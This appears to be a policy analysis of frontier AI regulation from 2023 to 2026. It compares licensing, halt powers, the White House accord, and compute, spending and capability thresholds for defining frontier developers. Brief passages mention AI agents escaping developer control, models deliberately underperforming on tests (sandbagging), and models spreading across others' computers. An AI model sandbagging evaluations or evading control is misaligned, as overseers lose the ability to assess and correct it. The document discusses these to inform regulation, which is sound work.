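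Confining rules to catastrophic risk at the largest companies leaves fewer goals to reconcile and draws a clearer boundary, but standards are still lacking. That is a bigger problem for licensing than for disclosure. If a company discloses imperfect tests, readers can judge them for themselves, but a licensing agency has to approve or refuse each model. Without a defensible pass mark, it may approve everything or refuse models arbitrarily. Smith himself wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy", although he took this as a reason to demand more evaluation.

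By late 2026, the first of Anderljung and colleagues' two conditions looks closer to being met, because AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant human supervision, have escaped their developers' control. But none of the recently disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The second condition is hard to assess because the United States has not tried compulsory federal audits. Waiting until lesser measures have failed is risky, since the failure could itself be a catastrophe.

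### How the demand changed after 2023

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licences, and Blumenthal and Hawley put them in a bipartisan plan. The next major attempt at regulation, California's SB 1047, did not require a licence, but it would have required developers to have outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The next proposals were less demanding. In June 2025 Amodei called for a federal transparency standard under which developers of powerful models would adopt policies for testing them and publish their plans for dealing with national security and other risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, but he thought a law might become necessary because companies could lose their incentive to disclose as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation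 'too blunt'* summarises his article). SB 53, which became law three months later, requires developers to explain their safety practices and report incidents, but does not give any official the power to approve a model.

Disclosure also had opponents. The White House told Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days.

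Outside checks returned in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as combining transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection with independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and added emergency orders. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under that bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

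On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions (dates from The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The federal government could therefore already stop a model in practice, using export law rather than a statute about catastrophic risk. This gave both lawmakers and companies a reason to write down who could halt a model, since a new law could give officials a more suitable power and also limit when they may use it.

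### Who could halt a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too imminent. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

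Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to get an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before halting a model, and it bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending one. The FRONTIER Act also rules out federal procedures other than its own, but only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk.

Both bills use the casualty and damage threshold that is common in recent US bills. The threshold applies to harm a model might cause, so officials could act before the harm occurs. Anthropic's bill covers harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts such as extortion or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent might therefore fall under the FRONTIER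 Act's stop power but not Anthropic's.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The proposal does seem weaker on the power to halt a model. A judge can act quickly in an emergency, but officials would first have to assemble a case, perhaps while the model was spreading across other people's computers. But requiring a judge's prior approval better protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection because it went through the June suspension.

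This kind of order works best against a company that runs the model on its own servers. The order cannot retrieve weights that someone has already published or stolen, and serving it on ten thousand operators would be hopeless.

| Law or bill | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside check | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published; contents largely up to the developer | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | None |
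| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Published | Within 72 hours | None required | None |
| EU AI Act | In a voluntary code of practice, not the Act | Without undue delay | The Commission can appoint independent experts | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Published; must meet federal minimum requirements | To the Commerce Department | Yearly audit; continuing verification for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
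| Anthropic's draft bill | Published | To the Commerce Department | Regular review by registered evaluators | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to reduce the risks they find. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists it, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, among the state measures that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

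That may change. In November 2026 Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

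Some members of Congress want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, disagree about licensing, and one proposal would give AI companies federal charters like those of banks. Any of these bills would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and could face a presidential veto.

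### Voluntary commitments in 2026

While Congress debated, the companies made promises. On 29 September 2026, the day that Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the deadlock in their headline, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which include all five of the leading US developers. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

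- monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

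On paper this goes beyond SB 53, which does not require an outside audit. But each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The text also includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

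Anthropic had made a more specific promise two weeks earlier. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a developer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see models during training and internal use, which an annual auditor might miss. How much they can do will depend on what each company lets them see and whether they are free to tell anyone else.

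## Should rules be triggered by a model, a company or a capability?

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, while dangerous capabilities are most closely tied to the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. A company's research spending is a rougher guide to danger, but a spending trigger also covers risks that do not come from any single model. A law can combine all three, and the most defensible combination uses compute or spending to decide which companies must test their models, then uses the test results to decide which safeguards those models need.

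A trigger is the fact about a model or company that brings it under a law. It is usually a threshold. For example, a US bank with $250 billion in assets gets closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve than a smaller one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a threshold partly by how early and how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because a company that decides for itself whether a law applies may conclude that it does not, a problem they associate with an earlier AI law in New York.

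### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using compute as the trigger. They start from scaling laws, the observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. More compute tends to mean lower loss, which tends to mean greater capability, which tends to mean more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

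Supporters of a training-compute threshold favour it mainly because it is practical. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. A law can therefore require them to protect the weights from theft before training begins. The company that supplies the chips can check the compute figure from its own records, without seeing the model's design or data.

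Training compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price. Most start-ups and academics would stay below the higher figure. A developer could get under the threshold by using less compute, but with the same algorithms it would get a worse model. It could lower a benchmark score much more easily, by training the model to do badly on that test.

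Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. Those results would mostly determine the safeguards, and the developer could drop any early precautions that proved unnecessary. A cruder measure should trigger less burdensome duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about registration, which would mean some extra paperwork for a company that the threshold caught by mistake. Restrictions on releasing a model would need a much better justification.

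### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, according to *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's policy primer based on her essay. Cohere is not among the 12 developers that Epoch AI found above 10^25 FLOP, so a rule based on more than compute could expose it to more regulation.

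One of her complaints is that no government has explained why it set its training compute threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Scaling laws do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, so nobody can show that danger begins at either threshold.

She also argues that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. These results are good evidence that methods and data have improved, but weaker evidence against compute thresholds, because they compare models by parameter count. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little.

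Other objections apply even if the compute figures are accurate. Under a compute threshold, two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Models for different purposes also need very different amounts of compute. Executive Order 14110 tried to allow for this with a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. At least two existing models could work with biological sequences without meeting the order's definition.

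She would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically, as the EU does when it sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. Regulators would examine the top 5–10% of models released each year, ranked on an index of several measures chosen for the risks regulators are concerned about. If Epoch AI's median forecast of 162 notable models in 2030 is right, they would examine 8 to 16 models that year. This would keep the workload steady, but developers could not be sure before training whether their models would make the list, because the ranking would depend on what everyone else released.

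Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the limited purpose a threshold can serve. They are right that a crude filter is tolerable when it catches too many models, since later tests can clear the harmless ones. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches those tests. Hooker's most important objections are therefore about the models a compute threshold misses, and events soon strengthened those objections.

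### How reasoning models weakened the link

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and generally improved further with more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models in those two fields, though its training very likely used less than 10^26 FLOP. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields.

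Heim and Koessler, writing before o1 appeared, knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they did not expect it to let models skip several generations of growth. They suggested that regulators add a roughly tenfold safety margin. That margin now looks necessary. With a 5- to 20-fold improvement, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like an unimproved one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. The smaller model may not catch up with the frontier, because the largest models can benefit from the same techniques, but it can still reach a level of capability that the threshold was meant to cover.

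Inference compute creates a different problem because it can raise a model's performance after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as models above it. This effect has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Counting inference toward the legal compute total would make coverage depend on how people use a model, so the same model could be covered for one customer and exempt for another. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing regime in which inference compute triggers a duty.

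Training compute is still useful for finding companies that are attempting very large training runs, but it has become less useful for ruling out danger from smaller ones.

### What counts as training compute

A regulator that accepts training compute as a proxy must still decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the first large run, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% when they wrote and other companies might fine-tune the same model many times. By mid-2025, however, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10–20% of the total. If a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total and 20% goes to post-training, its pre-training run uses 0.96 × 10^26, just under a pre-training threshold of 10^26.

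An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act defines training compute more broadly, to include work intended to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). Including synthetic data can greatly increase the total. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about a third as many operations to generate a piece of text as it would to learn from it. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model entirely on text from another model ten times its size. Generating the text would take another 10^26 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^26. If the developer had bought the text from another company, it might not know how much compute was used to generate it.

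Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions that a statute would have to answer:

- When a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- Does compute count if the developer spent it on an experimental technique that did not improve the model?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does a smaller model built to that design inherit its status?

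Hooker also raises the problem of systems that combine several models. In a "mixture of experts", only some parts of the model work on each request, and she recommends counting the compute used to train all the parts. It is less clear what to count when a company trains several models separately and averages their answers.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting training compute matters little when compute is growing about fourfold a year. They are right about small disagreements, since a 20% error equals less than two months of growth at that rate. But synthetic data and continual learning can change the total severalfold, depending on how they are counted, and states could count them differently, so that a model covered in one state would be exempt in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to adjust their methods to stay just under the threshold, and regulators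 to respond with investigations that don't improve safety.

A developer can also avoid a large training run by building on someone else's model. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also discusses distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour. A law could close part of this gap by adding the original model's compute to the new developer's total, but it would then also classify a student who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a large open-weight model as a frontier developer.

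It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects it to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a regulator worried about that capability should lower the threshold. That would cover smaller companies with less money to comply. Cheaper chips also bring smaller companies over the threshold, but they do not change how dangerous a model of a given size is, so Heim and Koessler warn that raising the threshold for that reason means accepting more risk. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover whoever leads the field or a fixed level of danger, which the few-actors argument has always left unclear.

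### A $1 billion spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions through entity-based regulation, which is triggered by a feature of the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research is covered if it works towards models that learn from broad data and can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, reasoning about as well as a typical person or better. The amount is illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute. Because planned spending counts, the law could apply before a company had trained any models.

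Supporters of company-based rules give three main reasons. The first is that leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than training methods, and legislators who are not AI specialists can follow those changes more easily. Banks and insurers face company-based rules because their products change constantly and a failure in the firm can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can focus on individual products because a manufacturer rarely does anything after shipping a medicine that makes it more dangerous.

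Their next reason is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. One model might be good at acting on its own but have no knowledge of pathogens, while another has that knowledge but little ability to act. Reviewers who assess each model alone could miss what the models can do together.

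A high threshold for covering companies exempts small ones and saves regulators' scarce time. Because the rules apply to companies rather than models, they also avoid disputes over when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between, regardless of what it called its models.

Some of these benefits come from the duties a law imposes rather than from what triggers them. A law could apply to any company that had trained one model with 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate security, staff and internal use of AI across the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, although the difficulties of counting compute would remain.

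The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to divide the research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar tactics. Banking law takes account of common control, labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. An attempt would also be conspicuous because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

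This is convincing about subsidiaries but less so about accounting. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that companies already track research spending for budgets and tax, and that standard tax definitions could help make their figures comparable. But the same chips can be used both to train models and to serve customers, and a large technology company has many projects that may or may not count as covered research. A company near the threshold could therefore classify its spending in ways that keep it below, though one well above the threshold could not.

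A fixed dollar amount also goes out of date. A $1 billion trigger that counted only compute and infrastructure costs would not have covered Anthropic in 2023 but would easily cover it now. As budgets grow, companies further behind the leaders will pass $1 billion too, though probably more slowly than models pass a fixed compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger could miss too much if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because the most advanced systems would pose distinct risks. For the many developers behind those companies, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and fear that strict controls on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty.

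### The California Report's doubts about company size

Bommasani and colleagues were less favourable three weeks earlier, in June 2025. Their *California Report* calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because many small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and it gives DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A threshold based on the size of a whole business might also catch a large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

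The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the report warns against customary measures that ignore what is special about AI, such as head count, and does not discuss a threshold based on AI research spending. Such a threshold would exclude a supermarket chain with a small AI team and include a laboratory with few staff and an enormous computing budget. DeepSeek remains a difficulty. Whether the $1 billion trigger would cover a company like it depends on total annual research spending, which a foreign government would struggle to verify. If a company can produce a potentially dangerous model while spending less than $1 billion a year, the trigger will miss it even if its spending is measured accurately.

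The report also advises regulators not to use training compute alone, and says it may work best as an initial screen if they use it at all. It generally recommends matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law to protect start-ups could exempt companies with low revenue, while a law against misuse could base its threshold on what models can do. The report also recommends letting regulators change the measure itself as well as the number.

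### Why capabilities are known late

If the fear is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, the natural trigger for rules is the model's ability to give that help. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all already set capability thresholds that lead to stronger security and deployment controls. Capability is still an imperfect guide to risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to attack and how well society can defend itself.

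The main drawback of a capability trigger is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and forecasts of capabilities are unreliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities may be hard to determine while it is still training, which is when some of the most worrying tendencies could emerge. A law that applied only after a positive test could not require a developer to secure the weights from the start of training.

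Tests are also easier to get wrong than a count of operations. A small change in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. A company can choose favourable tests or make its model underperform deliberately, and a deceptive model can underperform on its own. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability trigger could also discourage testing. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, but only one tests its model thoroughly and reports the danger. Only that company would come under the law, which would punish it for being careful and encourage others to test less. The public would also learn less about what new models can do, because it relies heavily on developers for that information.

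A company has less incentive to avoid testing if the law already covers it for another reason and requires it to test. It could no longer escape the law by not testing, but it would still have a reason to hope for a reassuring result, so the test needs an outside check.

Rules could also use general performance as the trigger, instead of dangerous skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Developers have a commercial reason to publish good scores on these benchmarks, so this trigger would discourage testing less than one based on dangerous skills. It would also cover developers close behind the leaders, whatever they spent. But a developer would know only after training whether it was covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that thresholds based on compute, revenue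 and spending are more common in regulation.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with three companies, a large laboratory spends $5 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with $40 million in revenue spends $150 million a year on research and has trained a strong reasoning model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A research company spends $2 billion a year but has no product and has not yet finished a large training run. Thorough tests would find dangerous hacking capabilities in both the laboratory's and the start-up's models.

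| Trigger | Large laboratory | Start-up | Research company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Covered | Exempt | Exempt until it trains a model that large |
| 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Covered | Covered | Exempt until it trains a model that large |
| $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| A dangerous capability found in tests | Covered | Covered, if someone tests the model | Unknown until it has a model to test |

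Every trigger covers the large laboratory, so the choice matters only for the other two companies. A trigger based on spending would cover the research company before it has built anything dangerous, when a regulator can still ask about its security and plans. A trigger based on revenue would miss it because it has nothing to sell. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP might also miss it if it found a far more efficient way to train models.

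A law that applied only to developers with both 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in spending would cover only the laboratory. If either were enough, it would also cover the research company but still exempt the start-up. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would bring in all three, but also many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above that level by the end of 2028, about twice as many as above 10^26.

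The hardest case for the few-actors argument is a start-up that builds a dangerous model without being rich or using an unusual amount of compute. A regulator could find the model by testing every new release that scored well on public benchmarks, without relying on the start-up to investigate itself. This would work reasonably well if the start-up kept the model on its own servers, but if it had published the weights, anyone could have copied them before the regulator learned of the danger.

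## Whom do the laws and bills count as frontier developers?

Most of these laws and bills define a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The American state laws and federal proposals then reserve the heaviest duties for companies that also have high revenue or spend heavily on AI. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, has no revenue or spending test, and lets officials add models below the threshold. Based on public information, both approaches probably cover the same five US companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They differ in how they treat less typical developers, such as a laboratory with no revenue or a start-up that builds on someone else's model.

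### From a comparison to a number

Government documents first used "frontier" to compare AI models with one another. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities. A drug-discovery system that can find new poisons might therefore have counted as frontier AI under the declaration, but it would not under any of the laws passed since.

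In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Their definition leaves out narrow AI and compares a model with "the most advanced models", dropping the word "today's" from the Bletchley wording. Read literally, the Bletchley wording covers any model as good as the best of late 2023, so more developers meet it every year. Under the Seoul wording, a model can stop qualifying as others overtake it. Companies joined by signing, so the list includes IBM, Samsung, Naver and Cohere, though Epoch AI found no model from any of these four trained with more than even 10^25 FLOP.

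Neither definition would work well in a statute, because a developer cannot know before training how its model will compare with others. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the Bletchley Declaration, instead required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. These thresholds applied until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No model on Epoch AI's list had been released above 10^26 FLOP by then, so the order may never have applied to a finished public model, though it also covered companies that were still developing one.

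The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order was revoked. The states and the sponsors of the main House bill copied it, including the phrase about integer operations, but did not copy the order's lower threshold for biological data.

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act comes closest to combining a comparison with the most advanced models and a compute threshold. Its stricter tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

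The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider criteria such as the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The EU can therefore cover a small but dangerous start-up that American rules would miss, provided that officials notice its model.

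The stricter tier has no minimum company size. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but they lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the legal provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, that would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $5 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The Stanford team that spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA would fall far below the threshold.

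### State laws and South Korea

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a company that trained a new model with more than 10^26 operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have covered a company that fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The cost condition could soon have become the more important one, since Heim and Koessler had already estimated the rental cost of 10^26 FLOP at as little as $70 million, and chips keep getting cheaper.

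In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 1047's definition. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation, but the law's duties don't cover them. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so perhaps he thought an imperfect threshold mattered less.

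SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, but all frontier developers must publish model reports and report incidents.

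New York and Illinois followed California. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments, and the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's revenue test instead. The Future of Privacy Forum found that Illinois' SB 315 defines frontier models and large developers in much the same way. Utah's HB 286 would have done so too, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, intends to bring it back in the coming session.

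South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree also set it at 10^26 FLOP, but a developer that crosses it has safety duties only if its system meets further conditions on how advanced it is and how much harm it could do.

### The federal proposals

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, the first version of the federal proposal, defined large frontier developers as companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that even the lower tier required $50 million in revenue, which no state law did.

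Representatives Obernolte and Trahan changed both tests before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, whatever its income. The company tests apply only to the two higher tiers, and use totals over the previous 36 months, including affiliates:

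- a large frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending;
- a very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

The spending total includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company classifies them in its accounts. It covers all kinds of AI, so a carmaker's research on self-driving would count. But spending alone does not make a company a frontier developer. Unlike the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, the bill leaves out a company that spends billions of dollars on research but has not yet started a large training run.

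Because the bill totals spending over three years, the annual budget that brings a company into a tier depends on how fast its spending is growing. A company with a constant budget reaches $1 billion by spending about $333 million a year. If its budget triples every year, as investment in the largest training runs roughly has, it reaches $1 billion only when its latest annual budget is about $690 million (690 + 230 + 77 is just under 1,000). For the top tier, the figures are about $3.3 billion and $6.9 billion. A fast-growing company, whose models may be changing most, therefore enters each tier at a higher level of current spending. This delays its entry only briefly, because the bill requires the totals to be recalculated on the first day of every month.

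Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, described the bill as applying only to "the handful of companies" that develop the most advanced AI (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That description fits the top tier. But the lowest tier has only a compute test, and it will eventually contain dozens of companies if Epoch AI's median forecast of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is even roughly right.

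The bill went to committee in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. The current Congress ends in early January, and if the bill has not passed by then, it has to be introduced again.

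Trahan's November revision may be the version that returns. The summaries by Broadband Breakfast and by Lau and colleagues mention changes to preemption, incident reporting and AI systems that build other models, but no changes to the tiers. The July definitions are the latest available until Trahan publishes the full text.

Anthropic's draft bill and its exact definitions are not public, but the bill builds on a framework the company published in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework covers only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Anthropic would certainly meet these criteria.

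The only federal instrument now in effect, an executive order that Trump issued in June 2026, defines frontier models by capability rather than by compute or money. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Pillsbury explains that developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, which makes it easier to leave the definition to an official's judgement, because a company that dislikes its designation can decline to take part.

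### The definitions side by side

The last column of the table is partly inference. Epoch AI has published estimates above 10^26 FLOP only for models from xAI and Anthropic, because the other leading developers disclose too little to make such estimates. OpenAI, Google and Meta have the hardware for runs of that size and have very probably completed some.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Model test | Company test | Who can update it | Companies it appears to cover |
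|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration, 2023 | As capable as "today's most advanced models"; some narrow AI | None | The signatory governments | Names none |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, 2024 | As capable as the most advanced models | Signature | The signatories | 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Samsung |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Commerce Department | No longer applies |
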